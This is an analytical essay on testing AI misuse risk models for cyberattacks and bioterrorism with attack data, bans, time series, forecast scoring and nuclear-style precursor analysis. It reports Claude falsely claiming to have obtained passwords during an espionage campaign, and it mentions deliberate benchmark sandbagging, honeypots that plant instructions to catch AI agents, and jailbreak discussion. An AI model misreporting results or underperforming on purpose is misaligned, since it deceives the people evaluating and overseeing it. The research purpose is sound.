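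Successive steps of an attack are hard to compare by raw counts because a change in one carries over to the next. If AI helps 22% more attackers run code and has no other effect, about 22% more will also encrypt files. The ratio of the two increases would be 1.0, which would hide AI's effect. The modeller should instead compare success rates among the attackers who reach each step.

Success rates can also mislead, because AI may bring less skilled attackers to the later steps. In the earlier two-step example, the success rate at the second step fell from 80% without AI (40 of 50 attackers) to 70% with it (43 of 61), although AI made nobody worse at that step. The comparison would therefore give a relative rise of 1.38 for the first step, when the true rise is 1.22.

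Attackers can also switch methods. In the first example, suppose 20 of the break-ins through software flaws came from attackers who would otherwise have bought passwords. Without switching, the counts would have been 160 and 150, a relative rise of 1.07. AI may well have caused the switch, but switching doesn't increase the number of victims. A modeller can partly guard against counting switched attacks as additional ones by registering a prediction for the two methods combined, which rose from 200 to 310 with or without switching.

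If AI also helps with the comparison step, the ratio will be too low. For example, if AI caused a 10% rise in break-ins with bought passwords, its full effect on break-ins through software flaws would be 1.52 instead of 1.38. The method measures how much more AI helps with one step than another, so it cannot detect help that applies equally to both.

### Sudden changes in access

An access shock is an event that abruptly changes who can use an AI model. Because it happens on a specific date, a modeller can look for a jump in attacks around that date instead of a trend. This assumes that nothing else changes the number of attacks at the same time, or before attackers respond to the shock.

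The release of a capable downloadable model is the most obvious shock to study, but slow adoption spreads out its effect. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, discussion of ways around AI safeguards and of reselling OpenAI credit did not increase until a few months after ChatGPT came out. Suppose a new model eventually raises attacks by 50%, and attackers adopt it at a steady rate over eight months. In the first three months, attacks would average only 9% above their previous level. A longer window would capture more of the effect, but it would also include later models, and Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has a new entry about every two months.

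An account ban disrupts one group's access to AI, so a modeller can compare that group's attacks with those of other groups. In August 2026, *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) reported a ban on a criminal network that apparently operated from Southeast Asia. OpenAI found that the network had used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages to victims, and write internal announcements. If AI mattered to this work, reports of the network's scams should have fallen after the ban, relative to reports of scams by similar networks.

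A ban may not remove access for long. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian-speaking malware developer who ran several ChatGPT accounts at once, so closing one would have changed little. Criminals can also buy access from one another. *Malla* (2024) identified 212 criminal services built on eight language models. If a banned group quickly finds a substitute, an unchanged number of attacks shows only that the group didn't need that account.

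The timing of bans creates a further bias, because investigators are more likely to notice a group when it is busy. Suppose a group averages 20 attacks a month, and a developer bans it after a month with 30. A return to the average would look like a one-third reduction caused by the ban. The modeller should compare the group with others that were equally busy that month and kept their access.

Regional restrictions on AI tools affect many people on the same day. In 2023, Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers in Italy who used GitHub, a code-sharing site, with GitHub users in countries where ChatGPT remained available. The chance that an Italian developer with an organisational affiliation published a software release fell by about half over the first two business days of the ban. The study found no systematic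 effect on these developers' total activity.

This study would be difficult to repeat with criminals. An attacker's country is often unknown, and anyone can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be elsewhere. Frank on Fraud (2025) describes scam workers who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. A two-day window would also be too short for ransomware, since one attempt in SaferAI's model takes about five person-days on average.

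The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days in 2026 lasted longer, but it was still too short for any effect to show up in counts of successful attacks. SaferAI's small-business baseline implies about six successes in 18 days. If the count had fallen to three, the modeller could not have attributed the drop to the suspension, because a count that low would occur by chance about one time in seven anyway.

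Substitutes would weaken the signal further. If a fifth of groups used Fable 5 and it tripled their attacks, losing the whole benefit would cut total attacks by 29%. If another model let those groups keep half the benefit, the fall would be 14%. Groups could also have kept using exploits and phishing messages they had already prepared. An 18-day gap is better suited to measures with thousands of events a day, such as automated break-in attempts, provided the modeller can link some of those events to users of the suspended model.

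Defenders also lose access during a suspension. According to OpenAI, people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If a suspension makes scams harder both to run and to recognise, the number of victims shows only the net effect.

### Breaks in a time series

An interrupted time series compares attack counts after an event with a continuation of the earlier trend. The usual equation is

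count = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c measures the jump at the event, and d measures the change in trend. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, the equation allows for growth that was already under way. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) reported one such simple comparison by the security company SlashNext, which found that phishing emails rose by 1,265% in the year after ChatGPT's release. That comparison does not separate how much of the rise came from the earlier trend, changes in detection or other causes.

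*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied the full equation to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using weekly reports from two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects internet addresses reported for malicious activity, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
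| Immediate jump in weekly reports (95% interval) | 1.12 million (0.63 to 1.61 million) | 722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Jump relative to the earlier trend | 24% | 76% |
| Change in the weekly trend | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | 10 (0.3 to 20) |
| Jump after allowing for persistent errors | 1.12 million (0.52 to 1.72 million) | 700 (58 to 1,342) |

The percentages come from projecting each fitted trend to the release date. The last row uses a model in which one unusually high week tends to follow another, and for scams it also adjusts for the price of Bitcoin. This model more than doubled the width of the interval for scams, and the change in their trend was no longer statistically significant.

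After the jump of 1.12 million malicious addresses, the estimated decline was 16,670 a week, which would have removed about 0.8 million by the end of the data, 47 weeks later. Luu and Samuel nonetheless describe the decline as trivial compared with the jump. The decline is uncertain, since its interval includes zero, but the estimates fit a mostly temporary rise at least as well as a lasting one.

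AI also does not easily explain the speed of the jump. The equation places the whole increase at ChatGPT's release date, while the forum discussions of jailbreaks and credit resale took months to grow. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which could have produced more scams aimed at worried customers or made people more likely to report them. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin would not necessarily remove either effect. Both databases count reports, so a new group of active reporters could cause a jump without any increase in crime. Luu and Samuel also advise caution about causality.

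Even a sound result from 2022 would provide little evidence about SaferAI's predictions, which concern much more capable systems. A modeller could apply the same equation to the jumps in cyber capability that AISI measured in April 2026. The test would need to cover enough months afterwards for attackers to adopt the new models. It would also need some way to rule out the effects of other events that spring, including the defensive measures that followed AISI's warnings.

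### Comparison series and control outcomes

Luu and Samuel note that a comparison series would strengthen their method. When no single series closely resembles the affected one, researchers sometimes build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected series. They choose the weights so that the average matches the affected series before the event. The estimated effect is the difference between the affected series and the synthetic control after the event.

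A modeller could apply this design to cybercrime by comparing scams in different languages. Frank on Fraud reports that AI translation lets a scam worker who speaks only Mandarin target victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. The modeller could therefore predict that scams in those languages will grow faster than scams in Mandarin. Suppose a weighted average of Mandarin-language scam reports from several countries matches past reports of Portuguese-language scams. If that average predicts 500 Portuguese-language reports in the test year and there are 650, the estimated effect is a factor of 1.3.

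This only works if AI doesn't affect the comparison series. But AI also helps Mandarin speakers write more persuasive messages in their own language, which would make the estimate too low. The weights can also overfit. With a dozen comparison series and only eight quarters of history, some set of weights will almost always match the past, even if the series are unrelated. The modeller can check for this by fitting the weights to the first six quarters and testing how well they predict the remaining two.

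Most published studies that apply these designs to AI concern legitimate work. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024), for instance, combines synthetic controls with difference-in-differences to study programming on GitHub. It also describes an earlier study of a question-and-answer site, which found that the number of questions about the programming language Python fell relative to those about R, another language, after ChatGPT's release. A comparison of attack steps follows the same logic. The earlier study shows that the method can work when researchers have complete, dated records of what everyone did, but nobody has such records for cybercrime.

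A simpler check is to use a control outcome, a quantity that AI should not affect but that changes in reporting or monitoring should. For AbuseIPDB, a modeller could use reports of traffic from old worms that spread without anyone operating them. If those reports also jumped by 24% in December 2022, more reporting would be the likely explanation. If they stayed flat, AI would become a more plausible cause, but so would anything else that affects only active criminals.

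Insurers could run a similar check by comparing ransomware claims with claims for stolen laptops. The same department handles both, and AI gives laptop thieves little help. A rise in both would suggest a change in the insurer's customers or policies. The check would miss a cause other than AI that affects only ransomware claims, such as a new law requiring firms to report ransomware.

### Traces of AI in individual attacks

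Incident evidence shows what AI did in a particular attack, so using it doesn't require separating AI's effect from a trend. It can also identify the model used, which attack counts cannot. Most incident evidence comes from developers' records of how people used their models and from malware that contains instructions for a language model.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. *FragBench* (2026) lists the case among incidents involving language models, records that AI carried out 80–90% of the work, and classifies the AI use as directly observed.

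Other security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out technical indicators, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would have let them look for the same attacker in their own data. Without these, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of the attacker and the AI's share of the work. Anthropic also reported that the group relied mainly on standard open-source hacking tools and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which limits what one can conclude about skill.

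Even if the 80–90% figure is exact, it is more relevant to attempts per actor, and it does not estimate uplift in the probability of success. If human labour were the only limit, and people still had to do 10–20% of the work on each attack, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. That is an upper limit, because somebody has to check the AI's false claims, and a spy agency may not have five times as many targets worth attacking.

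Proof that an attacker used AI does not show that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose AI raises the success rate at one step from 50% to 61% and never spoils an attempt that would have worked. Of every 61 successful attackers, all of whom used AI, 50 would have succeeded anyway. The share of successes that depended on AI is

1 − 1 ÷ uplift = 1 − 50 ÷ 61 = 18%

An investigator would find AI use in all 61 cases. If the uplift were 3, 67% of those cases would not have happened without AI. The incident files would look the same if the uplift were different, so estimating it requires a comparison with attackers who did not have AI.

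Malware that sends requests to a language model gives more precise evidence about the level of capability. *FragBench* records that PROMPTSTEAL, Google's name for the Russian malware Lamehug, used the downloadable model Qwen2.5 through the hosting site Hugging Face. An analyst can therefore tie the attack to a named model instead of guessing from what frontier models can do. PROMPTFLUX, which *FragBench* describes as an unfinished sample, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite itself every hour. However, as CrowdStrike's verdict on Lamehug showed, a prompt inside malware does not mean the malware works better. Such prompts also reveal only one kind of use, because an attacker who asks a chatbot to write ordinary malware may leave no trace in the finished program.

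Decoy systems can measure how common AI agents are among attackers. A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer that imitates a vulnerable server and records what intruders do. To detect AI, researchers can hide an instruction in the server's text, such as a request to run an unusual command. A conventional script will ignore it and a person will probably find it suspicious, but a language model may follow it. Researchers can also check response times, because an agent typically answers an unexpected question faster than a person could.

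Even rare false alarms can outnumber real detections in this kind of test. Suppose a decoy records a million visits, 10 of them by AI agents, and the test wrongly flags one ordinary visit in 10,000. It would report about 110 agents, 100 of them false. Agents may also learn to ignore hidden instructions, which would make the count fall while real use grew. And decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet, so they provide little evidence about gangs that choose their victims. The results are most useful for estimating how AI use changes among indiscriminate attackers, if the researchers keep the same test running alongside any improved version.

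AI developers' records could support a stronger comparison if researchers could match them to real attacks. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of banned accounts to hacking groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. With enough such matches, researchers could identify when each group first used AI, then compare the change in its attacks after that date with the change among groups that had not yet started using AI.

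The groups choose when to start using AI, which could bias the result. A gang may adopt AI because it is already expanding, in which case its attacks would have grown anyway. There may also be few groups left that don't use AI to serve as a comparison. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Google's researchers think so many groups now use AI that defenders should expect it to play some part in future attacks. Researchers may still be able to compare light and heavy users, but a group that makes little use of one developer's model may rely heavily on another's.

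### How large an effect has to be

Any of these designs can miss a real effect if attack counts normally vary a lot. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. In the weekly reports that Luu and Samuel studied, an effect of that size is a jump of about 15% in malicious addresses, or 19% after allowing for persistent errors. For cryptocurrency scams, it is a jump of 46%, or nearly 100% after allowing for persistent errors and the price of Bitcoin.

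Yearly ransomware totals are harder to work with. In the Chainalysis series, ransom payments fell by 36% in 2024. One change is a poor guide to normal variation, so the table also shows results for smaller typical changes. It treats the stated change as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, where a 36% fall is the same size as a 56% rise.

| Typical yearly change | Rise outside the normal 95% range | Rise that a test would detect 80% of the time |
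|---|---|---|
| Fall of 36% or rise of 56% | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Fall of 20% or rise of 25% | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Fall of 10% or rise of 11% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

If the fall in payments in 2024 was typical, payments would have to rise by a factor of 3.5 in a year for a test to detect the rise reliably. If AI triples the attacks of the groups that use it, and payments rise in proportion, total payments would rise by a factor of 1.6 if 30% of groups use AI and 2.2 if 60% do. The test would probably miss both. It could reliably detect a tenfold rise that affected at least 28% of payments, but SaferAI's small-business scenario accounts for only about 2.5% of them. Testing the double-extortion prediction therefore requires a narrower count than total payments.

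A comparison between two series reduces this problem only if they normally move together. If each has a standard deviation of *s* on the logarithmic scale and their yearly changes have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of their relative change is

*s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

With *s* at 0.45, the value that matches a 36% fall, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two series, a test could detect a 1.75-fold relative rise, compared with 3.5-fold using one series alone. At a correlation of 0.5 the comparison is no better than using one series, and below 0.5 it is worse. To detect the 1.38-fold rise in the example of software flaws and passwords, the correlation would need to be about 0.97. Break-ins that the same vendor records for the same customers might be almost that closely correlated, but counts from two different vendors probably would not be.

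### What firms would have to share

Modellers could compare the steps of an attack if they had monthly counts of how far each intruder got. Security vendors would need to separate these counts by entry method, so that modellers could see attackers switching from one method to another. Records from before November 2022 would be especially valuable because they show how the steps grew relative to each other before ChatGPT. Vendors could also include at least one control outcome from the same monitoring system, such as traffic from old worms.

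To study bans and suspensions, a researcher needs records from AI developers showing when each group first used a model, which version it used, what it asked for and when it lost access. Developers would also have to say when they changed their methods for finding misuse, since better detection can make AI use appear to spread.

Matching attackers to AI accounts requires data from both security vendors, who know which groups attacked, and AI developers, who know which accounts asked for help. Both have reasons to protect that data. They could replace email addresses and other identifiers with codes computed from a shared secret key, then send the codes to an independent body. The body could match identical codes without seeing the identifiers, and publish only the number of attacks by matched and unmatched groups. Criminals who use different identifiers for their attacks and their AI accounts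 would not be matched, so the unmatched groups would still include some AI users.

Firms might use a language model to sort millions of records by how attackers used AI, but people would need to check the labels. Hughes and colleagues used a model to sort forum threads. About 80% of the threads the model selected did discuss AI or AI-assisted coding, but its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong. Firms could have analysts label a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, and publish the error rates with the counts.

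## Scoring the predictions and revising the model

Once the outcome is known, the modeller has to work out how strongly it counts for or against the risk model and, if the prediction was wrong, what to change. With a registered forecast, the modeller can easily calculate the strength of the evidence. It is harder to find the cause of a wrong prediction, because even a sound model can produce one when the metric, the attackers or the defences differ from what the modeller assumed.

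### Calibration, scoring rules and likelihood ratios

Forecasters are calibrated if events that they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if their 90% ranges contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Only a long record can show this. Over ten forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges will miss at least two outcomes about a quarter of the time, while an overconfident forecaster whose ranges catch only 70% of outcomes will miss no more than two about 38% of the time. SaferAI's nine scenarios, with four risk factors each, could in principle supply 36 forecasts a year, but these would provide far fewer than 36 independent tests, because the same simulated experts made most of the estimates and one mistake in their reasoning could affect many of them.

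A forecaster can also be calibrated but uninformative, for instance by always quoting the long-run average. A proper scoring rule rewards precision as well as calibration, and forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of its square, those expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

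Parry and colleagues used a proper scoring rule for ranges to find the forecasters who had best predicted the laboratory trial of novices. They scored each person on 12 questions instead of relying on the headline result. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

The modeller can compare two models using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one model divided by its probability under the other. The modeller multiplies the prior odds of the two models by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the observation favours neither model.

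A prediction can succeed and still produce a ratio of 1. In the invented example of double-extortion attacks, the modeller expected 88 attacks, with a 90% range of 52 to 124, after 40 in the baseline year. Suppose the vendor counts 60, which falls within the range. If attacks normally vary by about 25% from year to year, in addition to chance variation in the count, a count of 60 would be as likely if AI had no effect as it is under the model.

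### A worked example

Suppose one version of a risk model predicts that attempts per group will triple, another predicts a rise of 1.3 times, and the observed rise is 1.5 times. The natural scale for comparing them is logarithmic, because the predictions are ratios and a forecast that is twice too high should count as much as one that is half the true value. On this scale, the observation is 0.693 from the 3× prediction and 0.143 from the 1.3× prediction. If both versions have the same predictive standard deviation, σ, and their errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio in favour of the 1.3× version is

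exp[(0.693² − 0.143²) ÷ (2σ²)]

The numerator is 0.46. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which covers everything that could separate the prediction from the count.

| | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range of the 3× version | 1.6 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 11.2 |
| 90% range of the 1.3× version | 0.7 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| Likelihood ratio for the 1.3× version | 4.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Probability of the 1.3× version, starting from even odds | 81% | 59% |

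With σ at 0.4, the observation falls just outside the 3× version's range and is moderate evidence against it. With σ at 0.8, the same observation falls within both versions' ranges and hardly changes the odds between them. A noisy metric therefore gives a weak test, even if the two versions' predictions differ by more than a factor of two.

A standard deviation of 0.4 is hard to achieve. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 0.4 could consist of 0.3 for the model's uncertainty about the average rise, 0.22 for ordinary yearly variation and 0.15 for errors in the metric. If yearly variation were 0.45, roughly the size of the fall in ransom payments in 2024, and the metric could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.8, the total would be about 0.8.

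Noise also makes misleading results more common. If the 1.3× version were correct, the result of a single test would still fit the 3× version better 15% of the time with σ at 0.4, and 30% of the time with σ at 0.8. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take, on average, about two independent tests at the lower σ and more than eight at the higher σ.

The result of this comparison does not establish that AI multiplied attempts by 1.3. Even with σ at 0.4, the 1.3× version would be favored by only 1.6 to 1 over a third version that predicts no change.

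### Diagnosing a miss

A modeller who predicted 3× but observed 1.5× should look for the cause of the gap in a fixed order, starting with the parts of the test they can check without judging the model.

| Check | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metric | Did the vendor count the same thing throughout? | Saved queries, a control outcome, the number of customers |
| 2. Baseline | Was the starting year typical? | Counts for earlier years |
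| 3. Capability condition | Had the AI system really reached the stated level, and when? | An independent repeat of the benchmark |
| 4. Attacker access | What share of groups used such a system? | Developers' account records, traces in attacks |
| 5. Indicator-to-factor mapping | Does a system with that score help as much as the experts said? | An uplift study |
| 6. Defences | Did potential victims become harder to attack? | Records of security updates and blocked intrusions |
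| 7. Model structure | Do real attacks follow the model's steps? | Incident investigations |

If one of the first three checks fails, the planned test did not really take place. For example, if the baseline year was 20% busier than normal, the rise over a normal year was 1.8 times, and the modeller should score that figure instead, provided the registration allowed such a correction.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. Training on the test questions can inflate a system's score. A score may also be too low because testers failed to draw out everything the system can do, or because the system deliberately performed below its ability ("sandbagging"). Murray and colleagues warn that either cause of low scores would make all their risk models underestimate risk at once. It could also undermine the validation, because attackers might already have been using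 the undetected capability in the baseline year.

Attacker access comes next because it can account for the whole gap. If AI triples the attempts of the groups that use it, and a quarter of groups do, average attempts across all groups rise by a factor of 1.5. The modeller can test this explanation by checking whether attempts by the groups known to use AI have roughly tripled.

The first part of the model itself to check is the mapping from benchmark scores to risk factors. When SaferAI's simulated experts expected less harm than the human experts did, they tended to argue that a system could master Cybench and still be of limited use, because the benchmark consists only of competition puzzles. A result below the prediction would support that argument. An uplift study can test it separately from the attack data while keeping defences the same for everyone, which is why the mapping is checked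 before the defences. Otherwise, a modeller could attribute any shortfall to the defences and never question the experts' estimates.

Model structure comes last because changing it affects every other estimate. SaferAI assumes that attackers succeed only by the routes in its model, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a complete model would add a term for other routes. If the listed steps give an 11% chance of success and an unlisted route independently gives 5%, the true chance is about 15%. Splitting an attack into more steps can make this underestimate worse, because experts who judge an attack as a whole may allow for routes that nobody wrote down. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same step, and the product of their estimates then does not match any real attack.

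After locating the fault, the modeller decides how far to move the estimate. In the example, the model predicted a 3× rise, with an uncertainty of 0.3 on the log scale, and the observed rise was 1.5×. With the quieter metric, whose noise is about 0.27, weighting the estimate and the observation by their precision gives a revised estimate of about 2.0×. With the noisier metric, the revised estimate is 2.7×. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 would treat one year's count as exact. The next test of the model requires new data, because the modeller has already used this year's count to revise it.

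Touzet and colleagues recommend repeatedly updating AI risk models in this way as evaluations, incidents and red-team results arrive. Each version should have its own number and date so that later readers can tell which version produced each prediction.

### How to limit excuses

A modeller can also use the seven checks to excuse a failed prediction, and a model that can be adjusted to fit any result makes no testable claim. To rescue the 3× prediction, the modeller only has to account for a factor of two. Four adjustments that each lower the expected rise by 16% are enough, and each would look reasonable on its own. The modeller could argue that the vendor missed some attempts, the system was slightly weaker than its score suggested, a few groups lacked access and some companies improved their security.

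Registering refutation criteria in advance makes it harder for a modeller to explain away a failed prediction. The modeller can register both the range of results that would contradict the model and the evidence each excuse would need. They could blame lost coverage only if a control outcome, such as traffic from old worms, also fell. They could blame low adoption only if the known AI users showed the predicted rise, and better defences only if update records showed an improvement of a size stated beforehand. Someone other than the modeller should decide whether the evidence meets these conditions.

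The modeller should leave the original forecast's score unchanged whatever the diagnosis finds, but can report an adjusted score next to it so that readers can see how much of the model's record depends on adjustments. The modeller should also inspect hits as closely as misses, because examining the metric only after a disappointing result would leave in place the errors that raised the model's score while correcting those that lowered it.

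Modellers can also register in advance how they would revise the model in response to different results. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the organisation running the laboratory trial wanted forecasters to say beforehand how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. After learning the result, which was lower than most had expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again reduced their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. The forecasts also moved closer together, but that does not necessarily make them more accurate.

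### Predictions that prompt a defence

Publishing a prediction can make it wrong. Suppose a risk model predicts that break-ins through software flaws will double because attackers will make twice as many attempts. Insurers read the forecast and press their customers to install updates faster. Half the companies do so, and attackers' success rate against them falls from 60% to 30%. Across all companies, break-ins rise to only 1.5 times their previous number. The prediction was useful and right about the number of attempts, but it is scored as wrong because break-ins did not double.

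Publishing a forecast may prompt defenders to improve their defences, which would change the outcome being predicted. Withholding a warning of serious harm to protect the experiment would avoid this but is hard to justify. The modeller can instead publish the warning and register two forecasts, one for unchanged defences and one for a stated improvement. The modeller should also register which measurement will decide between them, to rule out picking the matching forecast afterwards.

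Predicting attempts as well as successes also helps, since faster updates may change attackers' success rate sooner than their behaviour. In the example, attempts would still double, but successful break-ins would double only at companies that didn't respond and would not rise at those that did. Comparing the two groups is imperfect, because careful companies may have been safer all along and attackers may move on to easier targets. If attackers do move on, break-ins at the slower companies will more than double, and the model will appear to have underestimated the effect of AI.

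A forecast of more AI-assisted attacks can also raise the number reported, because vendors that read it may look harder for such attacks and find more.

### Rare catastrophes

For common crimes, the modeller can wait a year and count. Waiting is no test for a catastrophe that the model expects once in several centuries. If an event happens at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so *n* years without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

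3 ÷ *n*

Ten years without an event exclude a rate above 0.3 a year, or about one event every three years, but excluding a rate above 0.3% a year would take 1,000 years without an event. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk, but the limit is far too high to test most estimates. The limit also holds only if the rate is constant, whereas the worry about AI is that the rate will rise.

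The best-known estimates of this kind come from a 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

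Even this fivefold difference would be very hard to detect in the historical record. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and at 1.5% it is 86%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 250 such years. Even an epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1, which is too little to settle which estimate was right.

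Participants in the study also forecast when AI would reach the capabilities in question, and those forecasts could soon be checked. Most did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. The participants badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, but this does not show whether they were right about how much the capability would raise the risk.

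The experts' answers can still be checked for consistency without waiting for an epidemic. An unconditional estimate of 0.3% is an average over futures in which the capability arrives and futures in which it doesn't. If an expert gives that estimate and puts the risk at 1.5% when the capability arrives, they can assign its arrival a probability of at most 20%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, but the figures are consistent with experts thinking the capability was years away. Once o3 had met the condition, those experts should have raised their unconditional estimates towards 1.5%.

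The later survey by Parry and colleagues began after o3's result, and its median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The respondents were a different group, and they may have given the virology test less weight or expected better safeguards. But if the 1.5% figure were widely accepted as the risk once AI passed the test, the later median should have been higher. A modeller who uses the earlier estimate should explain the difference.

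Safeguards make waiting even less informative. In another scenario, the experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If governments require screening because of the higher estimate, a decade without the predicted harm could mean either that they averted a real danger or that the danger never existed.

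Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) separately estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.1%. The estimate rises to 0.6% if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also had a significant effect in a study of attack operations. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar ranges. The sixfold rise resembles the fivefold one in the institute's study, but this again compares judgements.

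### Near-accidents in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers also needed to check estimates of accidents too rare to count. They studied precursors, events that could have led to an accident if something else had gone wrong. The first risk analysis of US commercial reactors appeared in 1975, and a 1978 review recommended analysing precursors with the same methods. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this.

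*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. Analysts read the plants' reports of unusual events and select those in which a safety function failed or something rare happened, such as a complete loss of outside power. For each, they draw an event tree, a diagram of what could have happened next, and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. If a backup pump was all that prevented core damage and such pumps fail one time in 100, the event counts as a hundredth of an accident. Dividing the sum of these fractions by the years of reactor operation gives an estimated accident rate. For example, a sum of 0.8 over 400 reactor-years gives a rate of 0.2% per reactor-year.

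The first report covered 1969 to 1979. Analysts screened about 19,400 event reports, studied more than 500 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 per thousand reactor-years. In *Board Notification*, a memo to the NRC's licensing boards, Purple (1982) gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 and noted that the estimate was "much higher than past studies". He stressed that it was a contractor's assessment, not the NRC's position. Three events contributed heavily to the estimate, including Three Mile Island and a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Purple expected that changes the NRC had since required would remove about 85% of the estimated risk.

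Precursors therefore suggested that earlier models had been too optimistic, and they indicated what needed fixing. For 1980 and 1981, a similar analysis gave a rate about 14 times lower, which the analysts attributed to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. The selection rules and models later changed so much that Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer an overall trend from the programme's reports.

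The method is only partly independent of the models it checks, because analysts still have to calculate what would have happened next. An early NRC document lists testing the validity of risk analyses third among the programme's aims, after identifying important accident sequences and finding ones the analyses had missed. A later one offers only "partial validation". The programme is still running. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24.

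Collecting near misses doesn't help if people treat them as reassurance. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recalls that several near misses preceded BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped the well would hold because it had not yet failed catastrophically. A near miss shows that the last barrier worked once, but it may also show that the earlier barriers fail more often than the model assumes. The modeller should update the failure estimates for the last barrier and the earlier ones.

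### What a precursor of AI misuse would be

For AI misuse, the closest equivalent would be an attempt that got through several steps of a risk model before something stopped it.

| Feared outcome | Possible precursor | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a critical facility | An intruder uses AI to get from the office network into the industrial controls | The operator, incident responders |
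| A deliberate epidemic | An untrained person gets AI help with a dangerous virus and tries to order its DNA | The AI developer, the DNA supplier |
| Extortion on a very large scale | One person uses AI to attack many organisations within weeks | The AI developer, the victims |

The last kind has already happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month, with demands of up to $500,000. In a model of much larger campaigns, this completed crime counts as a precursor, and the analyst would ask what kept the number of victims at 17. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of connected events, so that evidence about one step updates the estimates for the others.

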